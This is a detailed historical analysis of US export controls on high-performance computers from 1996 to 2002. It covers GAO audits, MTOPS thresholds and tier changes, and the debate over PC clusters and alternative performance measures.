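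Three months later, China had let inspectors see some other goods but had not answered the first request to see a computer. GAO's auditors had asked to visit three computer sites in Beijing, and the Chinese government refused access to one. The record had not improved much by January 2002, when a Commerce official testified that the department was about 700 inspections behind, as McLoughlin and Fergusson report, and that China had denied access to advanced computers with possible military uses. The backlog included computers that had become too slow to fall under the controls but that the department still had to visit.

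### The Cox Committee

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee, under Representative Christopher Cox, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had given China technology during rocket launches. Its mandate also covered other transfers, including computers. The committee released its public report on May 25, 1999.

The committee found that China was importing more fast computers and linking smaller ones together to get more power. It judged that some computers had served military purposes, and that the line between private and state-owned companies in China was too blurred for anyone to verify who was using a machine. China's resistance to visits had kept the American government from checking. The committee wanted an annual intelligence assessment of the threat from computer exports to China, tests of how well exported computers could work together, and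 similar controls by other manufacturing countries. It also wanted a law requiring open verification in China, with lower performance limits and license denials if China did not cooperate. The Clinton administration agreed that inspectors needed access but said that no country would accept unannounced visits.

The 1997 law passed before this committee existed and eighteen months before its report, so McLoughlin and Fergusson are wrong to describe it as partly a response to the committee. GAO testified in 1998 that Congress had acted on allegations of improper sales to Russia and China. The committee more plausibly influenced an October 1999 provision directing the President to seek a more open verification agreement with China.

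### The missing threat assessment

On September 16, 1998, GAO published two audits of the 1996 decision, one required by the new law and the other requested by Senator Thad Cochran. GAO examined why the government had chosen its thresholds but did not say what the thresholds should have been. Its main finding was that nobody had assessed what particular countries could do with the computers.

The Commerce and Defense Departments had asked Goodman and colleagues for such an assessment in 1995, but their study covered only American military uses. Goodman explained that the government did not systematically collect the necessary information. The Defense Department had not made an assessment either. A former official said this was because nobody had asked it to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how foreign nuclear programs could use fast computers,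 but it played no part in the decision.

GAO reviewed the government's other sources, and none filled the gap. The intelligence agencies had ranked countries by their general weapons activity, without taking computers into account. A research institute had written a technical feasibility study, and the Defense Department's list of applications largely repeated the Stanford one. When the Defense Department insisted that it had "considered" the risks, Johnson told the senators that a person can consider something for 30 seconds and move on. Officials said there were no minutes of the meetings at which the agencies settled the policy, and the National Security Council refused to meet the auditors.

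Reinsch conceded that the administration had first asked which computers it could control, and only then looked at national security. He argued that a threat assessment would be useless by itself, because a weapons designer can do useful work on an ordinary PC, and no government could stop the sale of PCs. This is a good argument for a lower bound, and Goodman and colleagues had made a version of it, but it is less persuasive as a defense of the tiers. The administration had promised to match the controls to the risk of each destination, which it could hardly do without knowing what each one stood to gain.

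GAO also criticized the evidence that computers had become uncontrollable. The 1995 study gave only vague limits, such as that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. It never estimated what tracking would cost, even though its definition of "uncontrollable" depended on what government and industry were willing to pay. Johnson agreed with Cochran that, under this definition, a government could make any computer uncontrollable by refusing to spend anything.

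Reinsch replied that the study had made a forecast, and that the 1998 market had proved it right. Its authors had also seen confidential company data that they could not print. GAO's own export figures only partly support him. American companies exported 2,310 machines of 2,000 to 3,000 MTOPS between January 1996 and September 1997, but only 157 of 7,000 to 10,000 MTOPS, which is not many to keep track of.

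His stronger evidence was that buyers could expand small machines. Some computers exported with ratings below 2,000 MTOPS, or even below 1,000, could reach 5,000 or 6,000 once the owner added processor boards. Government agencies gave GAO no evidence that a country of concern had done this in violation of the rules. The follow-up study by Goodman and colleagues, published in April 1998, proposed that officials judge each computer by the highest performance it could reach, whatever its configuration when sold. GAO recommended that the government consider this, along with physical changes to computers bound for tier 3 that would prevent expansion. It noted that Goodman and colleagues, who had argued that such machines were uncontrollable, were now proposing a way to make them controllable again.

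### The value of computers to a nuclear weapons program

Only the Energy Department had assessed part of the risk by then. In December 1997, the House Committee on National Security had asked it and the Defense Department to assess the risk of selling computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. The Energy Department finished its study of nuclear weapons in June 1998 and concluded that a computer's value depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the designers have good data from relevant tests. GAO summarized the results by country.

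| Weapons program | Value of high-performance computers |
|---|---|
| China | The greatest potential effect, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests |
| India and Pakistan | Better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, thanks to data from their tests of May 1998 |
| Russia | A smaller contribution, because of its long testing experience, but more confidence in the reliability of its stockpile |
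| A beginner | Simple, rudimentary weapons, for which personal computers are adequate |

Supercomputers help a nuclear weapons program most when it has some test data but not a lot. A new program has no test data to put into a simulation, while Russia already had so much that a computer could add little. This makes the Sarov case less serious, since the 17 IBM machines went to the established nuclear program that needed them least.

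The thresholds were poorly suited to the range for India and Pakistan. A third of it lay below 2,000 MTOPS, where exporters did not have to notify anyone, although the government could still block a sale of any size to a weapons program. In the rest of the range, sales to civilian buyers needed no license unless an agency objected.

By September 1997 China had bought 77 American computers above 2,000 MTOPS and India 19, all without individual licenses. The Chinese machines averaged about 3,100 MTOPS. Senator Fred Thompson was amazed, and said that computers in this range had the greatest potential effect on China's weapons. He had conflated two findings, because GAO's summary gives the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS only for India and Pakistan. No one knew what the 96 machines were being used for, and GAO had not examined the question.

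Reinsch thought the debate exaggerated the importance of computers. He said that American engineers had developed every bomb in the arsenal with less computing power than many 1998 workstations had, and that skill, manufacturing technique and test data mattered far more. The Energy Department's findings do not really contradict him. American designers could check their calculations by setting off a bomb, and the department found computers most valuable to a country that might have to stop testing.

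There was still no country-by-country assessment of other military uses. The Defense Department had not finished its study by September 1998, partly because it had waited until July for information from Commerce. Like the 1995 study, the 1998 Stanford paper criticized the government for providing little information about which countries could use computers for which applications.

### Foreign availability and the Commerce Department's reply

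The law had also required GAO to examine whether tier 3 countries could buy comparable computers elsewhere. GAO found that they mostly could not. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market abroad, and they competed mainly with one another.

Only three Japanese companies competed worldwide. Two had sold nothing to tier 3. The third, Fujitsu, reported its sales by region, so GAO could not tell whether it had sold to tier 3. One German company had made a few sales to tier 3, and a British one had never sold a machine outside the European Union. Japan and Germany both had their own controls on computers above 2,000 MTOPS.

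The tier 3 countries' own machines posed little threat to this lead. American officials believed China's Galaxy and Dawning computers started at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's Param reached about 2,000. China had announced a 13,000 MTOPS Galaxy, but the officials could not confirm this. An Energy Department official said Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. The Chinese and Indian machines also relied on American technology.

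No American company reported losing a sale in tier 3 to a foreign rival. GAO concluded that foreign suppliers had had no effect on American exports, and that tier 3 countries could not buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from them without restriction. The first conclusion did little to weaken the industry's case, because American companies had little reason to lose sales while they could sell most of their machines to civilian buyers in tier 3 without a license. Reinsch predicted that if the government shut American companies out of a market, Korean, Taiwanese and European companies would be competing for it within nine to twelve months.

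The Commerce Department's written reply dismissed foreign availability as a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. GAO pointed out that the department had told Congress in March 1998 that the key to effective controls was setting them above foreign availability. At the hearing, Reinsch limited the remark to computers and admitted that GAO was probably right under the legal definition, but said it had given "the right answer to the wrong question".

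The definition requires comparable goods in quantity, which is a sensible test of whether a control makes American companies lose customers. But a weapons program might need only four, five or ten computers, and it could build them at great expense or get American ones secondhand. Reinsch's staff had found dealers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering machines above 2,000 MTOPS on their websites. German officials confirmed to GAO that they did not enforce American rules on resale. The Changsha server had also gone through a reseller in a territory with looser limits, and Hong Kong had bought 82 fast computers since the 1996 rule, five more than mainland China.

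Exporters' records did little to help trace such machines. One company gave the government statements from its resellers instead of the final buyers, and for several foreign sales it listed the computer's purpose as "resale". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reached a different conclusion from Commerce's, telling GAO that the United States itself helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

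Reinsch also made a security argument for exports. He said the President had adopted the Defense Department's proposal in 1995. As he understood its reasoning, the armed forces increasingly relied on commercial computers but accounted for less than 10 percent of the manufacturers' business. Exports brought in about half the manufacturers' revenue and paid for research that the armed forces would later use. This explains why the department responsible for judging the threat might have supported looser controls, but it does not show that anyone had weighed the benefit against what China or India would gain.

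Near the start of his testimony, Reinsch had shown a chip smaller than his fingernail. IBM planned to use it in workstations and larger machines from late 1999 or early 2000, and the chip alone was rated at well over 2,000 MTOPS. At the threshold Congress had set, even a computer with one of these chips would need a notice and a ten-day review before it was shipped to a tier 3 country, and a visit afterward.

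## Raising the thresholds, 1999–2002

The government first raised the 1996 limits in the summer of 1999. According to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999), industry analysts expected tens of thousands of 2,000 MTOPS machines to be on the market within months. Exports to tier 3 had already grown far beyond the 171 machines exported in fiscal 1997. GAO counted 4,092 high-performance computers approved for those countries between November 1997 and August 1999, nearly half of them for China. Only 141 needed a license, but the Commerce Department had to visit every computer that shipped.

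Officials also stopped using military applications to justify limits. By 1999 the national security agencies had concluded that no performance level separated militarily useful computers from harmless ones, which left controllability as the only basis for a limit. The White House declared that computers up to 6,500 MTOPS were uncontrollable because so many were on sale. Goodman and colleagues had expected the uncontrollable level to pass that figure in 1997.

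The new policy only had to last six months, instead of 18 to 24, and officials promised a review every six months. They also announced that they expected the next tier 2 limit to be between 32,000 and 36,000 MTOPS.

### Five increases in 30 months

All limits in the table are in MTOPS and come from the published rules. The notice level is the performance above which the 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling to a tier 3 country.

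| Announced | In force | Tier 2 limit | Tier 3 limit | Notice level | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 6, 1995 | January 22, 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 civilian; 2,000 military | None at first; 2,000 from February 1998 | Computers up to 7,000 would be widely available within two years |
| July 1, 1999 | August 3, 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military from January 23, 2000 | 6,500 from January 23, 2000 | Computers up to 6,500 were widely available and uncontrollable |
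| February 1, 2000 | March 10, 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 civilian; 12,500 military from August 14, 2000 | 12,500 from August 14, 2000 | Computers up to 12,500 were widely available |
| August 3, 2000 | October 13, 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 for both | 28,000 from February 26, 2001 | Computers up to 28,000 were widely available |
| January 10, 2001 | January 19, 2001 | Tier abolished | 85,000 | 85,000 from March 20, 2001 | Computers were widely available, and buyers could cluster PCs |
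| January 2, 2002 | March 3, 2002 | None | 190,000 | 190,000 from March 3, 2002 | Computers were widely available |

McLoughlin and Fergusson give the February 2000 limit for tier 2 as 30,000 in one place, but the rule in the Federal Register (2000) set it at 33,000.

The civilian limit for tier 3 rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, a factor of 27, in a little over 73 months. On average, it doubled about every 15.4 months. But it stayed at 7,000 for the first three and a half years, and then the government announced five increases in 30 months. If it had risen steadily at the average rate, it would have reached about 47,000 by August 1999, almost four times the 12,300 that the government chose. The January 2002 increase to 190,000 was the last before the government replaced MTOPS in 2006, as GAO later noted.

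The limit for military buyers in tier 3 rose much faster. It was 2,000 MTOPS until January 22, 2000, and 190,000 just over two years later, a 95-fold increase. Exports to nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programs still needed a license at any of these levels.

The waiting period in the 1997 law made each new notice level obsolete almost as soon as it took effect. The 6,500 level took effect nine days before the President announced its replacement. The 12,500 level took effect eleven days after he announced its replacement, and the 28,000 level lasted 22 days. In 1999 the White House asked Congress to shorten the wait from six months to one month. Congress reduced it to 60 days in October 2000.

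The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) set both the notice threshold and the license threshold at 85,000 MTOPS from March 20, 2001. Computers above that level needed a license, and those below it needed neither a license nor a notice. The ten-day review therefore no longer applied to any sale, although Congress had not repealed it.

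### How officials chose the limits

Officials started from the machines that manufacturers expected to sell in large numbers over the following months. GAO found that the July 1999 limits roughly matched computers with four and eight Intel Pentium III Xeon processors, which Intel expected to have on the market a year later.

The CTP formula gives the manufacturers' figures if each of these chips contains two computing elements that perform two 32-bit operations per tick. At 750 megahertz, one element has a theoretical performance of 2 × 750 × 2/3 = 1,000 MTOPS, and every element after the first adds 750:

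- One chip has two elements and a rating of 1,000 + 750 = 1,750.
- Four chips have eight elements and a rating of 1,000 + 7 × 750 = 6,250.
- Eight chips have sixteen elements and a rating of 1,000 + 15 × 750 = 12,250.

The new limits were 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones. The civilian limit was only 50 MTOPS above the rating of the machine it was meant to release from controls.

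The August 2000 limit came from a similar forecast, which GAO described that December. The fastest mass-market processor in August was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected a 6,100-MTOPS processor that autumn, and a four-processor computer based on it rated at about 24,000. They also expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. Officials added a small margin and set the limit at 28,000.

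Eight of the new 6,100 MTOPS chips would have a combined rating of at least 38,000 MTOPS, so the eight-processor machine must have used slower chips. The limit would be too low as soon as manufacturers put eight of the new chips into one computer. The administration seems to have expected something like this, since it scheduled the next review for December.

Johnson, the GAO official who had testified in 1998, objected to this method in May 2000. GAO noted that the government defined controllability partly by the volume of sales, but had relaxed the limits based on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next. The objection is sound, because the manufacturers wanted higher limits. But a limit based on past sales would often have been out of date by the time it took effect, particularly for the notice level, which had a six-month wait.

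The January 2001 rule cited the wide availability of computers and clusters of PCs, which had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, but it did not name any computer that justified a limit of 85,000. For the 2002 limit, officials again relied on a single machine, a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had written to the government in August 2001 to ask for a higher limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson rated one Itanium at 6,500 MTOPS and the whole server at 190,000, which is about 29 times as much rather than 32 because the formula discounts additional processors.

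### Thresholds and single processors

Intel's fastest desktop chip in early 1996 ran at 200 megahertz and could complete about one floating-point operation per clock cycle. Its CTP rating was therefore a little over 200 MTOPS, and the civilian limit for tier 3 was roughly 30 times that. By October 2000 the limit had risen fourfold, but the rating of the best mass-market chip had risen by a factor of 25 or 30, so the limit was less than five times the chip's rating. In March 2002 the limit was 29 times the rating of an Itanium.

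Over the whole period, the limit and the best chips grew by about the same factor, but at different times. The increases up to October 2000 only partly caught up with the progress in chips since 1996. Between October 2000 and March 2002, the limit rose almost sevenfold, while the leading chip in the government's justifications improved by about 7 percent, from 6,100 to 6,500 MTOPS. The last two increases reflected computers with more processors, and the possibility of linking smaller computers, much more than faster processors.

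Chip ratings also grew faster than clock speeds. The 750 megahertz Xeon's clock was less than four times as fast as the 1996 chip's, but its rating was around eight times as high. Much of the difference came from circuits that process several short numbers at once, which count fully toward CTP whether or not a program uses them.

### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

In the fall of 1999, Apple began selling the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer with a Motorola processor. In a television advertisement, Apple showed the computer surrounded by tanks and told viewers that the US government had classified it as a weapon.

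The advertisement had some basis in fact. Motorola rated the 400 megahertz G4 at 2,469 MTOPS, according to GAO, which put it above the 2,000 MTOPS at which the government began to treat a computer as high-performance. But the government had not classified it as a weapon. The State Department licensed weapons, and the Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods such as computers. The legal position of a Power Mac depended on the buyer:

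- Buyers in tiers 1 and 2 could have one without a license.
- Civilian buyers in tier 3 could have one if no agency objected to the exporter's notice within ten days.
- Military buyers in tier 3 needed a license.
- Buyers in tier 4 could not have one, but they could hardly buy any other computer either.

The Commerce Department was also supposed to visit every such Power Mac G4 that went to tier 3, even one sold to a design studio in Estonia. The same rules covered computers with AMD's 700 megahertz Athlon, an ordinary PC processor rated at 2,130 MTOPS. Intel's 733 megahertz Pentium III, rated at 1,710 MTOPS, fell outside the rules unless a computer had two of them. All of these special rules for tier 3 ended on January 23, 2000, when the notice level and the military limit rose to 6,500 MTOPS.

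News outlets reported a similar case in April 2000, involving Sony's PlayStation 2 games console. Japan's trade ministry had reportedly listed the console among goods with possible military uses because its graphics hardware could help to guide a missile, so exporters needed the ministry's permission for some shipments. This Japanese licensing requirement was separate from the American MTOPS limits and did not ban exports. Sony began selling the console in North America that October.

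A chip could also face tighter limits by itself than inside a computer. In July 1999 the White House raised the control threshold for general-purpose processors from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS, still below the G4's rating. By May 2000 civilian buyers in China and Russia could receive processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS without a license, and those in Israel and Saudi Arabia could receive processors of any rating. Manufacturers could also ship most of the other parts for four- and eight-processor computers to civilian buyers in tier 3. This was the best evidence for the claim that such computers were uncontrollable, since a buyer who could not import a complete one could import the parts and assemble it.

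### Changes to the tiers

Every announcement moved at least one country to a less restricted tier. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland from tier 2 to tier 1. The bureau gave no reason in the rule for these four moves, but the last three countries had joined NATO that March. Romania moved from tier 3 to tier 2 in June 2000, and Argentina from tier 2 to tier 1 in October. Laos, which the 1996 rule had listed in two tiers, was now listed only in tier 3.

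The three Baltic states left tier 3 one at a time. Estonia moved to tier 2 on December 28, 2000. The October 2000 rule had given two different dates for the move, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) issued a correction to confirm this one. Tier 2 ceased to exist three weeks later, and Estonia moved to tier 1. Lithuania moved directly to tier 1 in May 2001, and Latvia did so in May 2002, sixteen months after Estonia reached that tier.

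The same October rule abolished the separate limits for military and civilian buyers in tier 3. In 1996 the administration had justified these limits by the difference between the buyers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) instead said they existed because eight-processor computers had been harder to find, upgrade or assemble than four-processor ones. Better parts had removed that difference, so the agencies saw no reason for two limits. This explanation fits the 1999 numbers, which matched four- and eight-processor Xeon machines, but it does not address why military buyers should have the same access as civilian ones. Except where a buyer might be part of a weapons program, exporters no longer had to judge whether it was military or civilian, which they had often been unable to do.

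In January 2001 the administration merged tier 2 into tier 1, on the grounds that tier 2 countries posed no proliferation or security threat to the United States. The remaining tiers were still numbered 1, 3 and 4. Under the computer rules alone, Burma, Liberia and Somalia could now receive machines of any speed, as Britain could. The list still used the name Zaire, which the country had dropped in 1997.

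The merger also removed the limit for Hong Kong, through which the Sun server had reached Changsha four years earlier. A Hong Kong company could now import the fastest American computer without a license, while a mainland company needed a license for any computer above 85,000 MTOPS. Hong Kong buyers still needed American authorization to resell such a machine.

Tier 3 changed much less. GAO counted 52 entries in late 2000, slightly more than in 1996, partly because the bureau now listed Serbia, Montenegro and Kosovo separately. The tier still included Andorra and Vanuatu. The government had simplified the system mostly by lifting restrictions on countries that did not worry it, and almost every country still under control had the same limit as China.

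### Audits of the President's justifications

The President had to justify a higher notice level in a report to Congress. GAO reviewed several of these reports and found none adequate.

The July 1999 report covered foreign availability and military uses, but not the effect of those uses on American security, which the 1997 law also required. Instead, it argued that American security depended on a strong computer industry. It acknowledged that computers in the newly released range had important uses, including designing aircraft, radar and developing sensors for hunting submarines. It said these uses would have justified controls if the computers had not been so widely available. GAO agreed that computers were getting faster and that buyers could easily get the parts. But the report had implied more foreign competition than existed, and had not defined the terms on which the new limits depended.

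Johnson told senators in May 2000 that American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. Military buyers in Russia and China could by then import such computers without a license. He also said that engineers had used a 21,000 MTOPS machine to simulate how sound travels through a submarine and the surrounding water. The limit for civilian buyers was then 20,000 MTOPS, and it rose to 28,000 in October.

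The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications. Its source, the 1998 study by Goodman and colleagues, had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on machines of 20,000 to 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the new limit released. The Defense Department agency that wrote this part of the report told GAO it lacked the resources for its own study. It had included only 3 of the 10 categories in the 1998 study.

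The Defense Department replied that the 22 applications were only examples. It argued that almost every military activity benefits from computing and that a wide range of applications can run on almost any computer. This argument has some merit. The 1998 study warned that an application might also run on a slower machine than the one the study found it on, and the President's 1999 report observed that engineers tend to use the fastest computer they can afford. A complete list of 172 applications would therefore have overstated how much a foreign military stood to gain.

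This does not excuse the failure to assess the effects on security. The report reassured Congress that most countries in tiers 2 and 3 had little experience with such applications, but it also said that Russia and China had the expertise to use fast computers for submarines and advanced aircraft. It did not estimate what either country could do with a 28,000 MTOPS machine or mention India, where some organizations on the Commerce Department's list of risky buyers were using fast computers for military purposes. GAO had recommended a country-by-country assessment in 1998, but the Defense Department still had not made one.

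The main prediction in the case for 190,000 MTOPS was wrong. The President's report of December 2001 named ten companies and said that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the companies and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making such a server. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or not at all, because there was little software or demand for it. A market research firm had no record of shipments in the first three months of 2002.

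Defense officials told GAO that the forecast had come from the industry. Company representatives had said that the servers would flood the market, that China was the most important market in the long term, and that foreign competitors would take it if the limit stayed where it was. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability because, its officials said, the industry had already made its case informally. The officials had looked at the manufacturers' websites. The department's own data indicated that countries of concern bought few computers of this size, which undermines the claims that the computers were uncontrollable and that the old limit was costing American companies much business.

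The Commerce Department maintained that its review had been thorough and mentioned a market analysis, but did not give GAO a copy. The United States had raised the limit without the agreement of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary group of 33 countries that had succeeded CoCom, and State Department officials worried that this could make it harder to reach agreement on other controls. The law did not make an increase depend on the quality of the report, so the new limit had been in force for five months when GAO published its findings.

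The State Department accepted that the President's report had several shortcomings but argued that the higher limit was still right, because countries could link smaller computers to get the same power. This argument was not in the report, and the Defense Department had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was not equivalent to a single high-performance computer.

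## Clusters and the case against MTOPS, 2000–2001

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers connected by a network to work on one problem. Each has its own processor, memory and operating system. Each does part of the calculation and exchanges results with the others as it goes.

Suppose one PC needs 64 seconds to calculate how the weather over a continent will change in the next ten minutes. In a cluster of 64 such PCs, each can take one square of the map and finish it in a second. Each PC then needs the results from the edges of the neighboring squares before it can start on the following ten minutes. If this exchange takes a tenth of a second, the cluster is about 58 times as fast as one PC. If it takes a full second, the cluster is only 32 times as fast. Purpose-built parallel computers divide the work in the same way, but their internal links are much faster.

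### Why limits on single machines could not stop clusters

The CTP rules treated networked computers as separate machines, so the limits did not apply to a cluster's combined performance. In August 2000, a tier 3 buyer could import twenty new PCs of 3,500 MTOPS each, a nominal total of 70,000, although the limit for a single machine was 28,000. None of the PCs needed a license or a notice unless the exporter knew that the buyer was part of a weapons program.

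A rule that added the ratings together would have been very hard to enforce. A dealer who sells a PC cannot tell whether the customer will link it to others, and the customer can buy from several dealers. In 1999 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Intel alone had over 50,000 authorized dealers. CCRE, the computer industry's lobbying coalition, included the passage in *What Experts Are Saying About Export Controls & National Security*, a collection of quotations chosen to support its case.

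GAO concluded in December 2000 that the control system was ineffective because it could not prevent clustering. Its main evidence was that engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. A technical committee that advised the Commerce Department had reported this figure in May 1999, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed it in February 2000. So when the President announced the limit of 28,000 MTOPS that August, clusters with two and a half times that performance already existed.

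Clusters were also cheap. Livermore estimated that linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The software that made them work together was widely available, some of it free on the internet. Programming a cluster was no different from programming most commercial parallel computers, and universities around the world taught the methods.

Some of these clusters were in tier 3. GAO printed a photograph of one at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India. Another Indian facility, on the Commerce Department's list of buyers that might divert goods to weapons programs, advertised a system of workstations joined by commercially available links. GAO did not report how fast either system was, so the examples show that Indian engineers could build clusters, but not whether those clusters were as fast as a supercomputer.

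The 70,000 MTOPS figure may overstate the cluster's performance. GAO itself warned against multiplying one computer's rating by the number of computers, because this ignores the time they spend distributing tasks and exchanging results. Livermore judged that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. It is unclear whether this compares machines with the same nominal rating. If it does, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster performed like one of the best purpose-built machines rated at about 23,000 MTOPS, which would have been under the limit.

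But the figure was also old. Mass-market chips in August 2000 were rated about twice as high as Intel's best desktop chips of 1999, so a new cluster of the same size could have had a nominal rating of about 140,000. A third of that is roughly 47,000, still well above 28,000. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that GAO's conclusion holds despite the most obvious objection to its evidence.

The auditors discussed the figure of 70,000 MTOPS again at a Senate hearing in March 2001, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001). Jeffrey Phillips, one of the auditors, explained that this was the ceiling only for clusters of mass-market parts. Faster clusters existed, but they sometimes used controlled or proprietary components. Senator Thompson observed that the government was about to release computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS,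 more than anyone was known to have reached with mass-market parts.

Another auditor, Stephen Lord, explained that the 85,000 MTOPS limit came from Defense Department officials' projection of what tier 3 countries could achieve at the end of 2001 by clustering. Earlier limits had instead followed manufacturers' plans. Lord's team had not examined the projection's assumptions in any detail.

Senator Robert Bennett gave a more extreme example. Six weeks earlier, the internet provider Juno Online Services had announced that its free subscribers' idle PCs could together form the world's fastest supercomputer. Bennett worried that Saddam Hussein might use such a network without importing anything. This was not very realistic for military work, because the method suits problems that split into nearly independent pieces. A weapons laboratory would also be unlikely to send its calculations to thousands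 of strangers' home computers. Still, export controls had no way to deal with a buyer who used a computer remotely without taking delivery of it.

### What clusters could not do

In some calculations, a computer has to perform certain steps in order. If these steps make up 5 percent of a calculation, 64 PCs are only about 15 times as fast as one, even with a perfect network, and no number of PCs can be more than 20 times as fast. Purpose-built parallel computers have the same limitation, so such calculations are better suited to a machine with one or a few very fast processors.

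Problems that need an immediate answer are also hard to run on a cluster. Phillips told the senators that researchers can wait longer for results, but commanders in a battle cannot. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, managing a battle also requires collecting data from many sources at once, which favors a single large machine. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues had found that most applications above 10,000 MTOPS were military operations of this kind. The case for controls was therefore stronger for military operations than for weapons design, although Congress focused more on nuclear weapons.

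Officials at Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A computing center has to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data among processors, disks, networks and archives. Manufacturers supplied software that did this automatically, but owners of homemade clusters had to do it by hand. This was probably a smaller obstacle for the countries that most worried the government, because India and China, as Livermore noted, had plenty of skilled workers at low wages.

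Clusters were least able to replace traditional supercomputers from Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, which had specialized processors and could move data to and from memory very quickly. An official of the Pentagon program that supplied computers to military researchers thought these machines still had capabilities worth denying to other countries. Industry experts put the total market for them at about 300 a year. They were few enough to track and came from a handful of manufacturers, so they met the usual tests of controllability much better than a server with eight Intel chips did.

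It was uncertain how much the United States itself still needed these supercomputers. In April 2001 the Pentagon's science and technology office commissioned a two-week survey of users and software developers because Cray had asked the government to lift an import duty on the Japanese versions. The resulting report, *Survey and Analysis of the National Security High Performance Computing Architectural Requirements*, found no simple answer because the need depended at least on the application.

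Pentagon offices never agreed about clusters. GAO reported in 2002 that two senior Defense Department offices believed countries of concern could build clusters of more than 190,000 MTOPS, which would make all controls on computers ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought these countries still faced serious obstacles. In its October 2001 study, the Defense Department sided with these two agencies and concluded that foreign clusters did not justify lifting controls on every class of high-performance computer.

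The State Department replied that a cluster could do the same work in the vast majority of cases, including weapons design, if the user could wait a little longer. Los Alamos and Livermore were replacing central mainframes with networks and clusters. This is good evidence that clusters were useful for nuclear work, though the American laboratories had far more money and experience than most foreign ones. GAO agreed that clusters weakened the controls but noted that they were slower and less convenient than complete machines. Foreign users would avoid these drawbacks if the United States sold them complete machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS.

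### Errors in rating single machines

MTOPS had faults unrelated to clusters. In December 1997 the Defense Department brought together experts from government, industry and universities to decide whether the measure was still good enough. They found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its calculated rating by up to a factor of two, because manufacturers' designs varied so widely.

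The experts did not want to abandon the measure. According to GAO, they considered it effective for a single computing element and proposed modest refinements for machines with several. They also recommended that the government reconsider any measure every two years. An error of a factor of two did only about as much harm as a limit that was 15 months out of date, based on the average rate at which the civilian limit for tier 3 rose. The government had left the 1996 limit in place for much longer than that.

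By 2000, opinion had turned against MTOPS. Representatives of three computer companies called it archaic, and government experts agreed that it could not accurately measure new processors whose speed depended on moving data quickly inside the computer. The Commerce Department's advisory committee warned that the rules would treat equally capable computers differently.

GAO overstated one part of this criticism when it wrote that MTOPS depended heavily, "if not exclusively", on a processor's clock rate. Chips' MTOPS ratings had grown much faster than their clock rates since 1996.

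A more accurate measure would have made the limits fairer to manufacturers, but it would not have stopped anyone from linking computers below the limit.

### Twelve proposed alternatives

GAO collected twelve ideas from government laboratories, agencies, companies and academic experts, but did not judge whether they were feasible. Eight would have kept controls on computers but changed how the government rated the machines or set the limit.

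| Proposal | How it would work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Number of processors | Require a license for a computer with, say, eight or more | Experts disagree on what counts as one processor, and some are much faster than others |
| Power dissipation | Compare watts per MTOPS with the size of the box | Equally fast computers get different figures if their boxes or power supplies differ |
| Standard benchmark | Run a test program such as Linpack, which solves systems of equations | The score changes with the operating system, and designers could find ways around the test |
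| Actual sales | Set the limit at a multiple of the speed of a mass-produced chip | Sales data may be unreliable, and they do not reflect security needs |
| TOP500 list | Control computers fast enough for a chosen rank on the public list of the 500 most powerful | GAO reported none |
| Highest attainable performance | Rate a computer as if every processor slot were full | Buyers could still build clusters or install newer chips |
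| Performance of clusters | Raise the limit to what clusters could achieve, then 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS | There is no consistent way to choose the level |
| Memory bandwidth | Measure how fast data moves between processors and main memory, and perhaps count processors too | GAO reported none, as the Pentagon was still studying the idea |

One clear advantage of counting processors was that the performance allowed would rise automatically as chips improved. Officials had nearly done this already when they matched the 1999 limits to four- and eight-processor computers. A limit of eight processors would have had the same effect without a new rule for each generation of chips. It would also have made it obvious that the limit wasn't based on any particular military use.

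Sandia National Laboratory worked out how an index of sales might operate. Every six months, or when industry asked, the Commerce Department would decide within 30 days which American chips had recently entered mass production. A manufacturer would also have to sell a set number of computers, such as 100 or 500, in the United States and perhaps in tier 1 before it could export them freely to other countries. This would have answered GAO's complaint that officials relied on manufacturers' forecasts. The 32-processor Itanium server behind the 2002 limit would probably have failed the test. Some industry representatives doubted that the government could keep up with the market.

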